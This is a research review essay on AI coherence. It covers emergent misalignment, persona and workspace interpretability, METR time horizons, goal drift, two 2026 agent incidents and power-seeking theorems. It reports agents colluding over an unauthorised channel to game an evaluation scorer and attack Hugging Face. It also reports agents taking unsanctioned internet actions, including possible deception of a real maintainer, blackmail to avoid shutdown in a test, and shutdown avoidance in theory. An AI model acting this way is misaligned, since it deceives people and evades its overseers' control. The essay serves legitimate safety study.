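A network can also be disorganised because it learns the same idea several times. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if concepts that should be independent affect one another.

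Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. A small network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position. One line of breeding eventually produced an image of a skull. The researchers then took a network with the same layout, gave it random parameters and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

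The two skulls look the same, but the networks generate them differently. The bred network builds its skull from 24 distinct patterns, and its left–right symmetry appears in the early layers. Changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds its skull from a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a parameter distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other images and with a more common type of neuron.

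"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of learning matters. The bred network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before they produced anything like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. The trained network had the finished picture as its target from the start.

The evidence about language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. This suggests that it used different methods for stationery and for birds. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have learned either one general method for adding or simply enough separate methods to cover the common cases.

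The skull experiment was also unusually favourable to memorising. The network trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so it never needed to use symmetry to fill in a missing part. The compression argument gives the least reason to expect general procedures from this kind of training. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it becomes more unified, but have not done so. They compared ways of training, so their results don't show whether larger networks are more fractured than smaller ones.

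A fractured network can still behave consistently. The trained network draws a perfect skull, and GPT-3 gave the same wrong total three times in a row. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that such flaws are largely invisible on familiar inputs. They should matter more when circumstances change. For example, if a shop agent represented profit separately for setting prices and for ordering stock, it could learn to account for a new tax in one task but not the other.

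### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, suggests that a network's habits are not mostly separate. If they were, training it to do one thing badly should have left the rest of its behaviour alone.

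In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to find out what had changed inside the network. They picked out the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on malicious behaviour. The strongest of these was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the retrained models suppressed such answers. Several of the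 other nine directions involved sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad advice in the new examples, so training on those examples strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. The change was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1 per cent, and 120 examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

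This is evidence that the network organises many behaviours around characters, though not through a single switch. Different kinds of bad advice activated different mixtures of the ten directions and led to different misbehaviour. The toxic persona direction increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

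*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier pair of experiments with similarly mixed results. Removing one direction from a retrained model's activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent, but removing it only from what the retraining had added cut them only to 13 per cent. Other retrained versions had similar directions, possibly because they all came from the same original model.

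Graham and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code often contradicted itself. Their result is compatible with the findings above if such a model switches between characters. Suppose it answers every question as a villain in 17 per cent of runs and as a helpful assistant in the rest. Even if each character is perfectly consistent, two runs will disagree about 28 per cent of the time. Strengthening a second well-organised character can therefore make the model as a whole less consistent across runs.

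### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports another kind of organisation in Anthropic's Claude models, similar to the one global workspace theory proposes for the brain. According to that theory, the brain's specialised processes work mostly on their own but share a small amount of information through a common workspace.

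Researchers calculated a direction in a language model's activations for each word fragment in its vocabulary. Averaged over 1,000 texts, this direction makes the model more likely to produce the fragment, either immediately or later. They then looked for these directions in the middle layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" was active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

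Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same replacement of "France" with "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. In a wider test with 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active in the workspace.

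Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the workspace affected the model's answers more than the rest of the network's activity did. They split the representation of each hidden step into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from entering the workspace.

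The workspace typically holds about 25 of these directions at once, and much of the network's computation bypasses it. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the workspace's most active contents across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

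This weakens the argument that a system with more parts must have far more conflicts to resolve. Parts that share a workspace can use the same information without a separate connection between every pair. The network also seems to resolve some ambiguities during processing. When the researchers fed it a blend of two country names, activity in the early layers reflected the blend, but a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity shifted sharply to one country and stayed there, much as the Sokoban network settled on one route.

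But sharing information doesn't mean sharing a goal. In one test, researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The direction for "BUT" became strongly active, yet the model still argued for the option in 88 per cent of cases.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed directions related to the scenario being fake, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

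The method has important gaps. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single word fragment, doesn't show how the model combines them, and produces some results that make no sense to the researchers. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, but they wrote it after discussions with one of the study's authors and did not replicate the study independently. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the workspace changes with model size, so their results can't show whether it keeps up as networks grow more complex.

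### One model with many characters

A language model can write as an assistant, a villain or a medieval monk, so it is unclear whether we should expect coherence from the model or from each character. According to one view, the model is a simulator that predicts what a character would write next, and any goals belong to the character, just as a novelist can write a murderer who wants someone dead without wanting it too. Each character might then pursue a goal consistently even though the model as a whole has no goal.

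Some of the internal evidence fits this view. Gurnee and colleagues found that the workspace exists before developers train the model as an assistant, and that it doesn't seem to favour any one character's point of view then. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the assistant character to a single direction and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompts can push the model away from its usual character, and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

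Another view is that assistant training gives the model one stable character, which then plays other characters as an actor plays parts. Gurnee and colleagues compared an assistant with the same model before that training. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain had gone. While still reading the message, the assistant had "unsafe" and "dangerous" active in its workspace, whereas the earlier version had "pain" and "feels". When the assistant played other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active as its turn began, which did not happen in the earlier version.

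These signs show that the assistant's point of view can remain active while the model plays another character, but not that the assistant's preferences control what that character does. A better test would be to give one model the same choices in many roles and measure how much its usual preferences still influence what it chooses. Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt that the assistant character is very stable, since training on a few thousand examples about one subject was enough to make the model act like a villain.

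A character can be a unified agent for practical purposes even if it lasts for only one conversation. Having many possible characters can therefore make a model less consistent across runs, but it threatens persistence within a run only if the character changes before the job is finished.

### Measuring complexity and coherence together

None of these studies measured both internal complexity and behavioural coherence in the same models. The work on superposition relates a network's width to its prediction error but doesn't test whether wider networks contradict themselves less. Wang and colleagues studied the internal effects of training on insecure code, and Graham and colleagues studied the resulting contradictions, but they used different models and neither group measured how much complexity the training added.

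One direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same data, estimate how many features each has active at once and how much they interfere, and then count contradictions in each network's answers to repeated questions. Estimating the features is the hard part, because the result depends partly on the autoencoder used to find them. Researchers could instead keep the network's size fixed and vary what it learns, training one network only to run shops and another to run shops, write poetry and give legal advice, with the same amount of shop training for both. If the second network ran its shop just as well on average but less consistently, that would be good evidence that additional tendencies make behaviour less coherent.

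## Agents on long tasks and in real incidents

Most studies of networks' internal activity look at one answer at a time. Persistence within a run is visible only over longer tasks, so researchers look for it in tests that take hours or simulate months. Two security incidents in July 2026 added evidence about what agents do on the live internet.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, normally six times each, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the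 same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

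Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which would make it evidence of growing persistence. But a horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. An agent needs some persistence to finish such a task, but it can also fail because it doesn't understand the fault.

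### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation of these curves comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

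success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. To find the 80% horizon, we set the success rate to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T₈₀ ÷ T₅₀ = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322

The best AI system in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He thought this was close enough to his model's prediction, given the noise. He suggests that, if his model is right, long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

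Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have given it an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more often than a constant rate predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones.

Perhaps the risk of failure falls as a run goes on, so that an agent which gets through the early stages usually finishes. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

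success rate = exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for the people METR had timed. These values imply ratios of 0.15 and 0.05, so the ratio for Opus 4.5 lies between those of a typical agent and a person. Ord was puzzled that the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was nevertheless close to that of other agents, and suspected noise. This is plausible because METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

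The gap could also appear if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 18 hours on 60 per cent of tasks and half an hour on the other 40 per cent. With t in hours:

success rate = 0.6 × 0.5^(t ÷ 18) + 0.4 × 0.5^(t ÷ 0.5)

This agent has an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. On 28-minute tasks, it fails 2 per cent of the easier kind and 48 per cent of the harder kind. On tasks of several hours, it fails nearly all of the harder kind, but its overall success rate falls slowly because the rest are easy for it. The gap between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence that agents get steadier as they work.

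The 80% horizon is also unstable for a model at this level. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its 80% horizon substantially.

### The same task six times

METR reports that in repeated runs GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success had depended only on task length and luck, all six runs of a task would have had the same result less than 7 per cent of the time.

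Whether GPT-5 finished a task therefore depended mostly on the task, and its outcomes, at least, were highly consistent across runs. If it succeeded in half its runs on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence across the whole group would be only 0.17. Most of its failures were systematic, as they would be if some tasks were beyond its ability. A random loss of purpose partway through can't explain why it fails a task every time.

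Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses such agreement to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of the same task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long, even if different tasks have different half-lives. For example, an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes on some kind of task succeeds on a 30-minute task 71 per cent of the time, so two runs both succeed 50 per cent of the time, which is also its success rate on a single 60-minute task. If the risk fell during a task, the single task with the same success rate as the two runs would be more than twice as long, and if the risk rose, it would be less than twice as long.

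The median for the leading models was about 1.3 times as long on METR's original tasks and 1.4 times as long on the newer ones. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model, but did find evidence of rising risk for several. The evidence of rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only the newer tasks whose lengths METR had measured by timing people.

The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder from the start, the same result could appear with no change in risk during a run. Zhao, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can settle the question. So METR's data don't yet show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

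Recording when each run goes wrong would give a more direct answer. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, which end early if the agent makes a particular claim. For each step, the researchers estimate the chance that an agent ends the episode there, given that the episode has lasted that long.

### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

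METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained, state clearly what counts as success and usually need no other people. In follow-up work, performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake, a difference METR itself lists. An agent can therefore score well by trying things until one works. This persistence is useful, but it wouldn't help after a mistake such as sending a customer's money to the wrong account.

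Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on these curves, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents perform much worse inside companies. According to his analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the length of the real research tasks that its agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Real tasks differ from benchmarks in many ways, so the shortfall can't be attributed to lost persistence alone.

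METR extended its tests in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is a failure of judgement that a model could make while working faithfully on the assignment throughout.

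### Easy jobs that last a long time

Researchers can test a model's persistence separately from its ability to do hard tasks by making each step easy and the whole job long. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to do this. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are all simple, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person. Its worst run ended with $476.

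An event during the run, such as a misread delivery notice, could start a decline from which the agent didn't recover. The breakdowns didn't tend to occur when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up, so running out of memory isn't the obvious explanation.

Newer tests use larger business simulations. Vending-Bench 2 has an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on vending operations of different scales and lists other simulations, including a supermarket and up to four online shops that share a warehouse. *CEO-Bench* (2026) is another long business simulation. *AutoVend* notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions, which should help distinguish an agent that gave up from one that worked hard on a bad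 plan.

### Drifting away from an instruction

An agent can also keep working while its goal changes. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and had them trade in a simulated stock market while exposed to competing goals. In some trials, an agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its main one, then return to the main one. The researchers compared the agents' choices with those of an agent under no such pressure.

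Every agent drifted from its goal to some extent, especially when it had to adapt its behaviour over a long period or when other messages pressed it to change course. The amount of drift varied widely between models. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. These results don't suggest that greater capability makes a goal harder to keep.

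Further tests linked the drift to pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the record of the run got longer. An agent that has bought shares for profit fifty times may buy them again because it is continuing that pattern, even though its instructions now call for something else. If so, the agent drifts because it is too consistent with its recent behaviour. This differs from the hot mess hypothesis, in which many tendencies pull a system in different directions.

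*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same code and studies how an agent's context can undermine its goal. Newer models mostly resisted direct pressure, but many drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A model that seems to have a firm goal when it works alone may therefore be less reliable when it takes over work from others.

### Errors that lead to more errors

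Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a task that requires no judgement. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up at every turn, and asked for a running total. The models had a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so any failure was in carrying out the plan.

Small gains in accuracy per step make a large difference over many steps. Larger models carried out many more turns correctly than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

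But a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models made more mistakes per step as runs got longer, and the length of the text explained only part of the increase. To isolate the rest, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones.

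Larger models last longer because they make fewer errors, but they are no better at ignoring the errors they have already made, so some of the best evidence about size and persistence is mixed. Reasoning before each answer reduced this self-conditioning and let models carry out far more steps in one turn. Since developers now train most leading agents to reason, the weakness may matter less in practice than it did for the simpler models in the study.

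### The attack on Hugging Face

Controlled tests check whether an agent loses the goal it was given. In July 2026, a large group of agents kept pursuing a goal that nobody had approved. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR to investigate the incident, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

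About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR interprets their main aim as understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

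If that reading is right, the agents were strongly goal-directed. They pursued one outcome, a score that would count, and changed their approach when the scorer blocked it. Their persistence came partly from the group, since the message board could preserve a plan after any one agent stopped working on it. To persist in this way, the agents also had to be fairly united with each other, which is different from each network being internally united.

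The motive is still inferred from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is also a poor measure of how consistently agents behave across runs. The agents read one another's messages, so one agent's decision to join could have led hundreds of others to do the same.

### Ten runs out of 122

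Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

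The test consisted of 122 runs on two challenges, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without some of its usual safeguards against misuse. According to *Scientific American*, seven models took part, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything.

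In the most serious run, an agent built on Mythos 5 kept up a potentially deceptive effort directed at a real software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent behaving this way without specific instructions to do so. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that the maintainer was real. That affects how we judge the agent's conduct, but either way it pursued a goal persistently rather than erratically.

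Suppose we score a run as wrong if it contained any unsanctioned action and right otherwise. The share of wrong runs is 10 ÷ 122, or 0.08. With two outcomes, error-incoherence is one minus that share, or about 0.92. By this measure the misconduct was almost entirely incoherent, even though the worst of it was sustained and purposeful. Behavior can therefore be inconsistent across runs but persistent within a run, so a measure of one can't be used as a measure of the other.

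The 0.92 is only an illustration, because it pools different models and tasks, and behaviour that is rare across the pooled runs might be common in one model. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which a model acted without authority. If AISI had divided all the runs equally among the seven models, Mythos 5 would have had about 17, so it would have acted without authority in roughly half of them and its error-incoherence would be about 0.5.

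### What the incidents leave unknown

Neither incident shows how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. Both happened in cybersecurity tests where the agents were assigned to find and exploit weaknesses, and AISI had switched off protections that the public versions of at least one model would have. Incidents also get reported only if someone notices them. Nobody can estimate a general rate from these cases without knowing how many comparable runs passed uneventfully and how many unsanctioned actions went unnoticed.

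The incidents also can't show that complexity caused the behaviour. Mythos 5 may differ from the other models in AISI's test in size, training, tools and skill at hacking, and any of these could explain why it accounted for most of the actions. A less able model might have had the same inclination but lacked the skill to act on it.

Training, rather than complexity, could explain the misconduct. An agent that earned high scores during training by exploiting faults in the scoring program could have learned to look for such faults elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misconduct, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. To test the role of complexity as well, researchers would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and run the same evaluation on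 each many times.

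## What the evidence implies for power-seeking

According to instrumental convergence, money and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an agent with an unintended goal would tend to gather them even if it didn't want power for its own sake. Whether an incoherent system would do the same depends on how much coherence the argument requires. Part of the argument is mathematical, so we can add incoherence to that part and calculate what changes.

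### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed a formal theory of what agents do when they always choose optimally. Its main idea is a counting argument, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to him, in some order.

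| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The right-hand path, which has two outcomes, is best in four of the six cases. This is because it leads to more of the possible favourites, and it doesn't require any fear of death. If the path led to 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 per cent of the time.

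Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly the value an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. A position with one outcome is worth 1/2 on average. With two outcomes, the agent can take the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average, and with three, the best is worth 3/4. An agent seeks power when it moves to positions with more options.

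Being switched off leaves an agent in a single state with no way out. For most goals, the best policy therefore avoids shutdown if the agent could otherwise settle in any of several other states.

The proofs have strict conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller set, made up of different outcomes. The shutdown result also assumes the agent maximises its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cares only about the reward from its next step may have no preference for keeping its options open. For example, if each of two paths leads first to a single room, either room is equally likely to offer the higher immediate reward.

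Even an optimal agent doesn't always prefer the more powerful position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, a delivery driver might have to choose between a road to a junction from which she can reach three towns and a quicker road that serves only two of them. The junction gives her more options, but it is a detour if she is going to either of the towns on the quicker road.

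### Agents that choose imperfectly

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent doesn't need to choose optimally. They replaced the assumption of optimal choice with retargetability, meaning that changing a setting, such as the value of each outcome, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. For example, whenever Pac-Man's values lead him to choose death, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple makes him survive. At least twice as many settings therefore lead him to survive as to die.

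The result covers many kinds of imperfect agent, including one that picks better outcomes more often but sometimes picks a worse one, one that accepts any outcome above a threshold, and one that always picks the outcome it values least. It doesn't cover an agent that goes left whatever its settings, because changing the settings can't redirect it.

This breadth makes the theorem less informative about an agent's motives. An agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also go right two times in three, because two of the outcomes are on the right, and we would hardly say it was seeking power.

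However, reaching a randomly chosen outcome takes some skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that keeps losing track of its task is more like someone turning the wheel at random, so the theorem gives much less reason to expect it to gain power.

Greater ability can therefore strengthen the tendency to seek power. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of deadly traps, an agent can finish on far more screens outside the first room than inside it. For most goals, an agent that could reach all of those screens would leave the room. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to find the way out, so changing the rewards for the items it collects can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect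 toward different goals, and so more inclined to seek power.

### Adding noise to the choice

Suppose Pac-Man chooses the best path half the time and tosses a coin the other half. If his goal is random, his chance of going right is:

0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.58

| Share of choices made at random | Chance of taking a path with 2 outcomes over one with 1 | Chance of taking a path with 99 outcomes over one with 1 |
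|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Noise of this kind weakens the tendency but removes it only if every choice is random. The drop from 67 to 58 per cent is also small given the stakes. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

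Noise matters much more when gaining power takes many steps. Suppose a plan requires ten choices between two options, and one wrong choice ruins it. An agent that chooses at random half the time and correctly otherwise gets each step right 75 per cent of the time, so it completes the plan only 5.6 per cent of the time. If it chooses at random only a tenth of the time, it completes the plan 60 per cent of the time. Poor persistence within a run is therefore an obstacle to gaining power, unless the agent can notice and undo its mistakes.

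### Goals that change during a run

A noisy agent keeps the same goal after a mistake. A change of goal affects power-seeking differently, because gaining power often means giving up something now for a benefit later.

Suppose a shop agent can give up 1 unit of whatever it values today and get 3 units in twenty days. If its goal has a 1 per cent chance of changing each day, there is an 82 per cent chance that it will still have that goal when the 3 units arrive. The trade is then worth about 2.5 units to it, so it should accept. If the daily chance is 10 per cent, the goal has a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long. The trade is then worth about 0.4 units, so the agent should keep the 1 unit it has now.

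This protection works only if the agent expects its goal to change. An agent that got a new goal every morning and wrongly expected to keep it would invest every day, so it would start on each new goal with the resources it had saved for earlier ones. An agent that expected the change might try to prevent it, because a shop agent that wants to sell kettles, for example, will probably sell fewer if it starts wanting to sell fans. Tarsney notes that keeping one's final goals is a commonly proposed instrumental goal.

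Changing goals make an agent less likely to accumulate power if each new goal uses up what earlier ones saved.

### Objections to the theorems

Tarsney discusses two philosophers who doubt the case for convergent power-seeking. Gallow argues that some definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue your goals effectively without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but real opportunities to gain power usually require giving something up. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show what they are supposed to show and provide little support for fears of catastrophe. Both mainly argue that the case hasn't been made, and neither claims to have refuted it.

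Developers don't choose rewards at random, so the figure of two in three isn't the probability that a real product will seek power. It is a share of the possible ways of assigning values to outcomes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained system may also not pursue its reward at all, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

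The theorems also concern power over an environment, which an agent can sometimes gain without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each would give way if another suggested something else, so each has complete power over the order without limiting anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

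### How much goal-directedness the argument needs

Tarsney defends part of the claim in a more general setting but assumes a very coherent agent, one that maximises expected utility and is certain that its utility function will never change. He treats power as the range of probabilities the agent could give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If the position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

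Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so often neither option gives more power in this sense. Suppose a merchant will end up with one of four suppliers. In one position, the merchant can rule out any one supplier, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, the merchant can raise one supplier's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Merchant's preferences | Chance of a good result if the merchant can rule one out | Chance of a good result if the merchant can favour one |
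|---|---|---|
| Happy with any supplier except one | 100% | 83% |
| Happy with only one supplier | 33% | 50% |

A merchant who is easy to please should want the first position, and one who is hard to please should want the second. Even if we know a merchant is perfectly coherent, we can't predict which position they will choose without knowing something about their goal.

The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain almost complete control, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve that way. Tarsney thinks that if even the most powerful agents can't expect to gain such control, and trying is risky, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do. Incoherence could therefore reduce power-seeking indirectly, because a system too disorganised to have a realistic chance of taking control would have less reason to try, even if it had a fixed goal.

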